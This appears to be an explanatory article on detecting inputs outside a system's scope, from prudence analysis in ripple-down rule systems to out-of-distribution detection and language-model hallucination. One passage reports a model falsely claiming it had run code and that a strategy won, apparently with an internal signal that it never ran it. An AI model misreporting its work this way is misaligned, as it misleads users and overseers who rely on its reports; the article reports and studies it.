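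Recording so many attributes causes false alarms. If cases arrive in random order and a path has already handled $n$ of them, the chance that the next value of a measurement will be the highest or lowest so far is $2/(n+1)$. For $m$ unrelated measurements, the chance of at least one warning is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^m$$

If a system warns whenever any of 32 independent measurements falls outside the range seen in earlier cases, the chance that a new case triggers a warning is almost 100 percent after 10 cases, 47 percent after 100 and 6 percent after 1,000. These warnings occur even if the rule is always right, so a path that few patients follow may keep producing false alarms for years.

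### Tests on thyroid cases

In *Prudent Expert-Systems with Credentials* (1995), Edwards and colleagues tested the method on a knowledge base built from 1,610 cases. It flagged every error, with a false-positive rate of 47 percent. They proposed that staff could skip checking the 53 percent of cases with no flag. These two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for correct warnings, so they probably describe only the cases that the program interpreted correctly. Looking back on the study in 1996, Compton and colleagues put the share of unnecessary warnings at about 40 percent.

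Edwards and colleagues also had the program search for rules that fitted the case but lay on paths it had not followed. This search proposed the correct conclusion in 14 percent of the misinterpreted cases. It can succeed only when the knowledge base already contains the correct conclusion.

For a larger test, Compton and colleagues replaced the human expert with a set of rules that a machine-learning program had derived from the data. They started with an empty knowledge base and ran 21,822 thyroid cases through it, repeating the experiment with the cases in four random orders. When the knowledge base gave a wrong answer, this simulated expert added an exception. The correct answers came from an older expert system, GARVAN-ES1, so the experiment measured how well the new system reproduced the older one's conclusions.

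When the simulated expert corrected every error, the program flagged 92 percent of them. In a harder version, the simulated expert corrected only the errors that the program had flagged, as a laboratory would if it checked nothing else, and the share flagged fell to 86 percent. About half of the misses in this version occurred because the simulated expert had never added a needed rule, so one missed error could lead to others.

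In the harder version, the program was wrong in 2.8 percent of cases, or about 610. It flagged roughly 525 of these errors and missed 85, which is 0.4 percent of all cases. It also gave false alarms on about 15 percent of cases, or nearly 3,300, so about one warning in seven pointed to an actual error. Checking the same number of cases at random would have found about 17 percent of the errors instead of 86 percent.

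Compton and colleagues call these results "extraordinarily good" because the program began with no rules. That seems fair for a method of building a knowledge base, because the expert can use each warning to see where to add a rule. The results are less convincing as protection for patients, since a laboratory that interpreted 100 reports a day would issue two or three undetected errors a week.

Compton and colleagues attribute the human expert's perfect record in 1995 to better rules, but the data may also have helped. The 1995 study's records came from a larger pathology service than the later study's and had many more attributes unrelated to the thyroid. Compton and colleagues blame these attributes for the higher rate of false alarms, but each extra attribute is also another chance to flag a real error.

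### Unusual combinations of ordinary values

Compton and colleagues also tried the method on classifying positions from two games. The chess data had 3,196 positions from one kind of endgame, and the tic-tac-toe data had all 958 possible final boards. The table also includes a version of the thyroid test that stored values by conclusion instead of by rule path.

| Test | Share of errors missed | Undetected errors as a share of all cases |
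|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, all errors corrected | 8% | 0.2% |
| Thyroid, only flagged errors corrected | 14% | 0.4% |
| Thyroid, values stored by conclusion | 52% | 1.4% |
| Chess | 19% | 0.3% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 28% | 1.5% |

False alarms occurred on 7 percent of the chess positions and 14 percent of the tic-tac-toe boards. Compton and colleagues concede that both games were probably poor choices for the test. In tic-tac-toe, the contents of one square mean little without the others, and each square can only be X, O or empty. Once the boards following a path through the rules have included all three possibilities for every square, which can happen after as few as three boards, that path can never trigger another warning.

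Storing values by conclusion fails because several paths may lead to the same conclusion. Suppose another path to "underactive thyroid" covers patients who take thyroxine tablets irregularly. Some have high thyroxine because they took a tablet just before the test. If the program combined the two paths' records, the 47-year-old's thyroxine of 32 might fall within the combined range, and the program would give this patient, who may have a tumour, the wrong diagnosis with no warning.

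Even with separate paths, the method treats each attribute independently. Compton and colleagues examined the 47 thyroid errors that the program missed while all errors were being corrected, and found that nearly all involved results close to normal. One slightly abnormal result does not change a conclusion of "normal", but several together may. Each of these values had already occurred in some patient on the path to "normal", so none triggered a warning.

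The program could instead keep a table for each pair of attributes and flag any pair of values it had not seen together. With 32 attributes, each path would need 496 tables. Compton and colleagues thought that pairs would probably be enough for pathology, because rules in one large medical system had only one or two conditions on average. Tic-tac-toe would need tables for three squares at a time, since a winning line has three. For continuous measurements, the program might also have to track ratios or differences. More simply, it could store every distinct combination of values and flag any new one, but Compton and colleagues expected this to produce many more false alarms.

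To reduce false alarms, Compton and colleagues proposed a second knowledge base that could cancel warnings. The expert in the 1995 study had said that most false alarms were obvious and that rules to prevent them would be easy to write. Under one such rule, the highest TSH yet seen would be no reason to doubt a diagnosis of underactive thyroid. If the case was also unusual for the cancelling rule, the program would restore the warning. They had not tested this.

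They also recorded "credentials" for each rule, including how many cases it had handled and how often an expert had corrected it. A doctor could then distinguish a new rule from one that had handled thousands of cases without a correction. But a rule's credentials don't show whether it fits the current patient. If the patient's disease is missing from the knowledge base, the system may still apply a rule with an excellent record, and that record could make the wrong answer more persuasive.

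### Later methods and a test on bank transactions

Later researchers replaced the simple list of values with other warning methods. In rated ripple-down rules, a neural network receives a 1 for each final rule that applies to the case and a 0 for each that does not. It learns which conclusion usually goes with each pattern, and the system warns when the network and the rules disagree. The network can use relationships between rules, but it does not receive the original values, so it could not detect a pregnant man if no rule mentioned the patient's sex.

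In *Online knowledge validation with prudence analysis in a document management application* (2011), Dazeley, Park and Kang tried this method with human expertise on a system for monitoring and classifying health documents. They also studied what happened when the developer relied entirely on warnings to decide what to correct. They report that the system remained surprisingly robust even when warning accuracy dropped quite low.

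Ripple-down models keep the ranges of values and add a statistical test for outliers, which estimates how likely a number outside the stored range is to belong there anyway. Maruatona, Vamplew and Dazeley (2012), in *Prudent Fraud Detection in Internet Banking*, compared this method with the neural network on 2,000 poker hands and 1,755 real online-banking transactions, testing the transactions' numerical and categorical features separately. The percentages in the table come from their counts for the first of the network's two settings.

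| Data | Warning method | Errors flagged | Correct cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker hands | Neural network | 73% | 57% |
| Poker hands | Outlier test | 7% | 4% |
| Bank, numerical | Neural network | 68% | 72% |
| Bank, numerical | Outlier test | 13% | 5% |
| Bank, categorical | Neural network | 72% | 76% |
| Bank, categorical | Outlier test | 98% | 22% |

Maruatona and colleagues conclude that both methods are practical for detecting fraud, but their counts do not support this for the neural network. On the bank data, it flagged correct conclusions slightly more often than wrong ones. The other setting did no better than chance overall. The outlier test missed most errors in the numerical data. It issued a warning only if more than two-fifths of a transaction's attributes looked unusual, so a single extreme value, such as a very large transfer, would not have triggered one.

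The outlier test did well on the categorical data, but the result is hard to interpret because the counts imply that the rules were wrong about 86 percent of the transactions, even though the simulated expert that taught them was right 73 percent of the time. No bank would deploy rules with so many errors, and flagging every transaction would have caught every error. The simulated experts for the other two datasets were only 60 percent accurate, which may explain some of the poor results there.

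In *Evaluating accuracy in prudence analysis for cyber security* (2017), Maruatona, Vamplew and colleagues combined warnings based on attributes with warnings based on the structure of the rules. In a 2018 follow-up, *Rapid anomaly detection using integrated prudence analysis (IPA)*, they report that the combination brought a net improvement in accuracy on public datasets.

### Use in pathology laboratories

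Ripple-down rules have worked better in practice than these tests of the warnings might suggest. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, which St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used from 1991 to 1995 to write comments on laboratory results. A trainee pathologist built most of its roughly 2,000 rules while it was in daily use. PEIRS commented on about 100 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using it after installing a new information system that could not exchange cases with PEIRS.

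Members of the same group helped found a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the technology. According to the company's documents, laboratories at more than 90 sites use over 800 knowledge bases to produce more than 28 million patient reports a year. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training, and the typical rule takes a minute or two to add. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules. Compton owns a small stake in the company.

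Ripple-down rules have also done well on unfamiliar data in at least one case. IBM researchers used them and several other methods to clean up street addresses in India. All the methods performed similarly on addresses from the area used to develop them, but the ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country. A plausible explanation is that the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should look like, while the other methods had learned statistical patterns from one area.

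More than 80 percent of the patient reports produced with Pacific Knowledge Systems' software go out without a person checking them. Laboratories can set the level of checking, so a patient's protection depends partly on the laboratory's choice. The 80 percent figure shows that laboratories trust the rules. To judge whether that trust is justified, a laboratory would also need to know the number of errors in the unchecked reports, which the figure does not include.

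## Neural networks and unfamiliar inputs

An expert can read a ripple-down rule and see the assumptions behind it, but a neural network has no such rules. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. Any assumptions about the inputs are spread across those weights, where nobody can list them. The training examples are the closest thing to a statement of the network's scope. Researchers therefore test whether a new input could have come from the same source as the training data, a task they call out-of-distribution detection.

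An image classifier has the same basic defect as the clinic's two-disease program. Its last layer gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A standard image classifier assigns a probability to each class it was trained on, and these probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. A network trained only on cats and dogs therefore divides the probability between "cat" and "dog" even when the photograph shows an aeroplane.

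If a network that was never trained on aeroplanes is shown one, the image belongs to a new class and any answer the network gives will be wrong. A dog photographed in fog is a familiar class under new conditions, and "dog" may still be the right answer. Flagging the aeroplane is therefore useful, but flagging the dog may be a false alarm. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that designers often want a network to cope with fog rather than flag it.

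### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest indicator of an unfamiliar input is the highest probability in the network's output, $\max_k p_k$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this number is misleading if read as the probability that the network is right. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 percent on random noise. But its confidence was usually even higher on real digits, so ranking inputs by confidence still helped separate digits from noise.

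They measured the ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the noise.

Confidence can also rise as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this almost always happens in ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks are made of linear pieces, so the class scores grow at constant rates far from the training data, and the gap between them keeps widening. If two classes have scores of $2x$ and $x$, confidence in the higher one is 73 percent at $x = 1$ and 99.995 percent at $x = 10$.

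Another family of indicators measures distance from the training examples. The distance is between features, the numbers that the network computes just before the class scores. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

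Here $f(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is their average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ measures how much they vary within a class and how they vary together. A difference from the average counts for more in directions where training images of the same class vary little.

Suppose a network that classifies cats and dogs has only two features. The first averages 2 for dogs and −2 for cats, and the second averages 0 for both. Within each class, the features are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat" by four times the first feature. The network ignores the second feature because it doesn't help tell cats from dogs.

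| Image | Features | Confidence in "dog" | Squared distance from dogs | Share of dogs at least as far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 2.5, 0.5 | 99.995% | 0.5 | 78% |
| Cat-like dog | 0.2, 0 | 69% | 3.24 | 20% |
| Aeroplane | 2, 6 | 99.97% | 36 | 1 in 66 million |
| Wolf | 2.1, 0.3 | 99.98% | 0.1 | 95% |

A detector based on confidence would flag the cat-like dog but miss the aeroplane, while one based on distance from the training data would catch the aeroplane. Both would miss the wolf, because the network has no feature that separates wolves from dogs.

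Real networks fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A designer can also train several networks from different random starting points and see whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced these groups of networks as a way to estimate uncertainty. If $p_m$ is the output of network $m$ and $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, then the disagreement among $M$ networks is

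$$D(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

If one network gives "cat" a probability of 99 percent and another gives "dog" 99 percent, the disagreement is 0.92 bits. If both give each label 50 percent, the picture is ambiguous to both, but their predictions are identical, so the disagreement is zero.

The hope is that networks trained on the same pictures will agree about similar pictures and give different answers for others. Li and colleagues object that more training data makes the networks agree about everything. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the networks would agree even about a picture of an aeroplane, though it would still be unlike anything in their training data. In a small experiment that used a statistical approximation instead of separate networks, they found that detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

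### When unfamiliar images look more probable

A classifier estimates the probability of each label given the image, while a density model estimates the probability of the image itself, which is closer to the denominator in Bayes' rule. Many researchers expected density models to give unfamiliar images low probabilities.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a density model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, a density model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per pixel value and new photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference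 is about 3,300 bits an image, or a factor of $2^{3300}$ in probability density.

Two other types of density model made the same mistake, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. However, a model trained on images of house numbers did not rate images of animals and vehicles as more probable than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained this by how much the pixel values vary. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around the average. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximation for the difference in average log probability:

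$$E_{\text{new}}[\log p] - E_{\text{train}}[\log p] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c} \alpha_c^2\,\big(V_{\text{train},c} - V_{\text{new},c}\big)$$

The sum runs over the three colour channels, $V$ is the total variance of the pixel values in a channel, and $\sigma^2$ is a fixed constant of the model. The network's weights determine $\alpha_c^2$, which cannot be negative. The three differences in variance were 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5, so the house numbers are more probable under the model whatever weights training produces. As a check, Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixel values of images towards grey, which raised the probabilities of those images.

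Just as the weighted coin's most probable sequence was a hundred heads, Glow gave its highest probabilities to images of a single colour, which look nothing like the training photographs.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) offers the related explanation that simple images get the highest probabilities and complex ones the lowest, and it corrects the score for complexity. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attributed the problem to image backgrounds. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, an image's log probability rose with its share of black background pixels (correlation 0.85). Handwritten digits have a lot of black background, which would raise their probability.

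Their repair uses a second density model, $p_0$, trained on copies of the same data in which typically 10 to 20 percent of the values have been replaced at random. The damage destroys the shapes but leaves the general background. The score is

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

If both models describe the background equally well, the background cancels out and the shape of the object determines the score. This is a straw-model comparison with the sign reversed, so a low score is the warning. However, the digits scored close to zero, so neither model fit them clearly better. They stood out only because most clothing scored above zero.

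Ren and colleagues also tested the methods on DNA. They trained models on short fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested them on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Indicator | Digits, after training on clothing | New bacteria, after training on older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of one network | 0.734 | 0.634 |
| Average confidence of 20 networks | 0.857 | 0.695 |
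| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.525 |
| Probability under a density model | 0.089 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.994 | 0.755 |

The bacteria are the more realistic test, since biologists keep discovering new ones and a diagnostic program would encounter them. Distance was almost useless on this test, which Ren and colleagues suggest is because the new classes lie among the old ones in the family tree. The likelihood ratio did best, but it still ranked about a quarter of the pairs the wrong way round. Ren and colleagues had also tuned it on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, so unfamiliar examples had given it some help.

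Li and colleagues argue that no improvement in density models will solve the problem, because the useful quantity is the probability of the image under the unfamiliar source divided by its probability under the familiar one. The numerator is the missing term in Laskey's formula. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar values assigns −2 and 2 the same probability, so they look equally suspicious, although an unfamiliar value is far more likely to be near 2. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would detect unfamiliar values better, because it would assign lower probabilities to values further to the right.

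### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that classifier-based detectors recognise unfamiliar objects mainly by the absence of familiar features. Training gives a network features that respond to things such as fur or wheels. An unfamiliar object activates fewer of these features, so its highest class score is low and the detector flags it without having found anything new in the image.

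In one study, a network was trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A familiar object strongly activated about ten of its features on average, while an object from the other four classes activated about six. To find out which features mattered, the researchers blurred the main object in a set of photographs and recorded which features weakened. The features that normally respond to an object and raise its class score explained almost all the variation in the scores of unfamiliar objects.

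If the hypothesis is right, hiding a familiar object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. They also predicted that training on extra classes would help, and adding 80 classes to a network that had to recognise ten raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. The blurring result is stronger evidence, because broader training might improve a detector for other reasons.

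The hypothesis implies that a detector will miss a strange animal standing next to an ordinary dog, because the dog activates all the usual features. It also fits cases where a network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar one it knows, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*.

### What no detector can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether any method trained only on familiar data could detect unfamiliar inputs in general. They call detection learnable if a method, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best result its type of model allows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar data sources under consideration.

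If those include every possible pair, Fang and colleagues proved that no method succeeds, except with trivial models that have no real choice to make. The difficulty comes from inputs that both sources can produce. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of all cases is unfamiliar, and an input $x$ has probability $f_I(x)$ under the familiar source and $f_O(x)$ under the unfamiliar one. With equal costs for both kinds of error, a detector should accept the input when

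$$(1-\alpha)\,f_I(x) > \alpha\,f_O(x)$$

Familiar data reveal only $f_I$, just as the clinic's records of patients with A and B reveal nothing about disease C.

Ruling out such overlaps is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable when three conditions hold together:

- For every input, the available models include at least one that would flag it.
- The models have limited flexibility, in the sense of a finite VC dimension, as ordinary neural networks do.
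- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a model can accept as familiar.

Fang and colleagues proved that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, some standard fully connected network architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a CIFAR-10 image can take about $10^{7398}$ forms, so the result gives little assurance in practice.

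They also found that a detector based on the nearest training examples will eventually succeed if a minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the range of inputs is bounded, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. This result helps with the aeroplane example but not with the wolf. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability, under which several of the negative results become positive. The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector, but a designer who knows something about which unfamiliar inputs are likely may still build a useful one.

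### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have often tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs by training a network on one dataset and showing it an unrelated one. In a lecture, Dietterich (2021) said that this is easy to study but seldom matches real use, because a network that reads postcodes is unlikely to be shown pictures of clothing. Inputs from new categories are more realistic. For example, one of his projects classified small stream animals into 54 groups, but a net dipped into a stream can also catch animals from other groups.

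Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With each threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, detectors based on the networks' outputs also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs containing several objects also produced uncertain outputs, because more than one label could reasonably apply. Confidence and similar measures separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

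In tests, the usual remedies had drawbacks or worked only in narrow cases. Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images improved its detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on familiar classes under new conditions by more than 10 percent. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar images that came later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice.

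Performance improved slowly as networks grew larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and its error was above 5 percent even with features from the largest network. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the same features, which is too strong because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. However, a real detector would not have the labelled examples that this classifier was given.

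A user may care more about whether the answer is wrong than whether the image is unfamiliar. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied how to catch a classifier's confident errors on familiar classes. Distance methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at this than the classifier's confidence alone. Shin and Kim's explanation is that distance in the full set of features mostly measures how clearly the classes separate, which confidence already reflects.

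They therefore discard the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measure distance in what remains. The comparison is with correctly classified training images of the class that the network has just predicted. They convert this distance and the confidence into percentile ranks, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combine them:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

They chose the weight $w$ using ordinary images only. In 382 of 385 tests on altered or naturally different images, the combination ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone, and the losses in the other three were negligible. The improvement was smaller than this count suggests. For two versions of one network, AUROC rose by only 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points. The method helped most where confidence alone was a poor guide to errors.

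An alarm also gives little information about what has gone wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but gave heavily overlapping scores to very different kinds of unfamiliar image. A doctor who received such an alarm could not tell a faulty scan from a new disease. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. The best signal of a stuck actuator was how unusual the lander's state was. A different detector did best when the lander's dynamics changed, though with some delay.

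Vision-language models make it harder to define what is unfamiliar. They learn from huge collections of captioned images and can compare a photograph with any phrase, so they have no fixed list of classes. *OODBench* (2026) tests them on 40,000 pairs of objects and categories, with common categories shown under new conditions, and finds that the models still make errors.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, instead drew the boundary separately for each model. They collected about 31,000 images for 560 phrases, covering recent developments, fictional objects and unusual viewpoints, among other things. For each of 37 models, they set a similarity threshold so that only about 5 percent of ordinary images would match any of the phrases. A model counted as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and its own phrase passed that threshold. The best model recognised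 80 percent of the full set and 60 percent of a harder subset. On the harder subset, models released in 2022 averaged 48 percent and those released in 2025 averaged 52 percent.

Some of these failures may be errors in the benchmark. Many labels came from web searches, and Luo and colleagues built the harder subset from images that matched their labels poorly, which would also select mislabelled images. The newest models they tested date from 2025. Their method shows that an image can be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to another, so a designer who replaces a model has to measure the new model's limits.

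## Language models and questions they cannot answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. If a user asks about something the model's training text never covered, these probabilities still add up to 1, and the model often writes a fluent answer. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that contained invented court cases they believed were real.

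Unlike the clinic's two-disease program, a language model can reply "I don't know". It can give that reply at the right time only if something in its computation differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and that difference affects what it writes. A search engine can supply facts the model never learned, but the model still has to detect when a search has not found the answer.

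### Asking a model how confident it is

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own estimate of whether it can answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such estimates. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown the question with its own proposed answer and asked whether that answer is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict it from the question alone.

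On multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, the larger models were well calibrated: about 80 percent of the answers they gave 80 percent confidence were right. P(True) became more accurate when the model could look at several of its own attempts before judging one. P(IK) also worked well on tasks like those used in training. On new tasks it still helped to separate easy questions from hard ones, but its probabilities were often wrong. This seriously limits its use for detecting out-of-scope cases, because users most need the estimate when a question is of a new kind.

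Kadavath and colleagues also replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which made the models less accurate and less well calibrated. As with the catch-all hypothesis, comparing the listed answers with each other does not show whether the best of them is good enough.

The training that turns a language model into an assistant can damage its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that this training increased the average gap between the two from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points on a set of exam questions.

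### Comparing several answers to the same question

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. Their program asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

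$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

(This is the version for models that reveal only their text. When the token probabilities are available, the program can use them to weight the groups.)

Suppose a language model is asked where a minor novelist was born and gives ten answers. Five mean Leeds, three mean York and two mean Hull. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

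| Ten answers | Entropy of the exact wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five Leeds, three York, two Hull, all worded differently | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| Ten different cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Leeds every time, in ten different wordings | 2.30 | 0 |

Grouping by meaning keeps differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. The last row also shows that the method can miss errors the model repeats. If the novelist was born in Bradford but a widely copied web page says Leeds, the model may answer "Leeds" every time. All ten answers are then wrong, but the entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Groups of image classifiers fail in the same way when they all give an aeroplane the same wrong label.

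Sampling can also miss a model's uncertainty by chance. If a model gives a second answer one time in ten, ten samples will miss that answer 35 percent of the time. Conversely, a question with many correct answers, such as "Name a city in Yorkshire", gets a high uncertainty score even though nothing is wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which does not group answers by meaning. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it must generate several answers to every question and then compare them. A follow-up, *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), trained a simple classifier to predict the score from the model's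 internal activity during a single answer. The classifier's success suggests that this activity already contains some of the information that semantic entropy gets from comparing several answers.

### Features that respond to familiar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for signals inside a language model of whether it knows about a particular person or thing. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these directions became active when the model read the name of a person or film it could recall facts about, and others became active when it read a name it could not recall facts about.

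Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model used these signals by changing them artificially. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat model more likely to refuse a question, while strengthening the "known" direction when the question was about an invented athlete made it more likely to make up an answer. They had found these directions in the base model, the version before assistant training. Since the same directions affected refusals in the chat model, assistant training had apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

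*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, but when a question contained a familiar name, features for known entities suppressed that default and the model answered. It answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied that he played chess.

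The mechanism also failed without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper by other people. The researchers think Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The signal therefore shows whether a name is familiar, not whether the model can answer the question about it. Image classifiers make the same mistake when a new class resembles one they already cover.

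A more recent method translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes a coding session in which the model could not run code. It wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a game, then reported that it had run them and the second had won decisively. The translation of its internal activity at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Anthropic found the example by searching transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and the activity came from an early version of the model, so the example does not show how often this happens. The translation also comes from a trained model and could be wrong. But if it is roughly right, the model had a signal that the result was false and reported it anyway.

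### Why grading can reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such behaviour partly to a model's initial training and partly to how developers test it afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues show that for a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from plausible false ones. They consider a classifier that sees an equal mix of the two and labels a statement true if the model assigns it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate must be at least roughly twice the classifier's. No classifier can do well on facts that follow no pattern and appear rarely, such as most people's birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated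 Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a forerunner of this work, derived a similar lower limit for well-calibrated models even under ideal conditions.

These results do not make hallucinations inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor predictor of text. So the argument needs a second part to explain why assistants don't decline to answer more often.

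Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good as declining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, would rank first on accuracy because it got 24 percent right, but it got 75 percent wrong. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined the rest.

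Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If the model's confidence in its answer is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Declining scores zero, so answering is better only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t$. Expanding both sides and cancelling the common term $-pt$ leaves $p > t$. A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of one point, 75 percent a penalty of three, and 90 percent a penalty of nine.

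The rule rewards a model for using whatever signal it has, but does not create that signal. A model that is 95 percent confident in a consistent error will exceed even the 90 percent threshold. Training with penalties could lower its confidence on the kinds of question that appear in training, but the argument does not guarantee that this would carry over to other kinds, and P(IK) was least reliable on new tasks.

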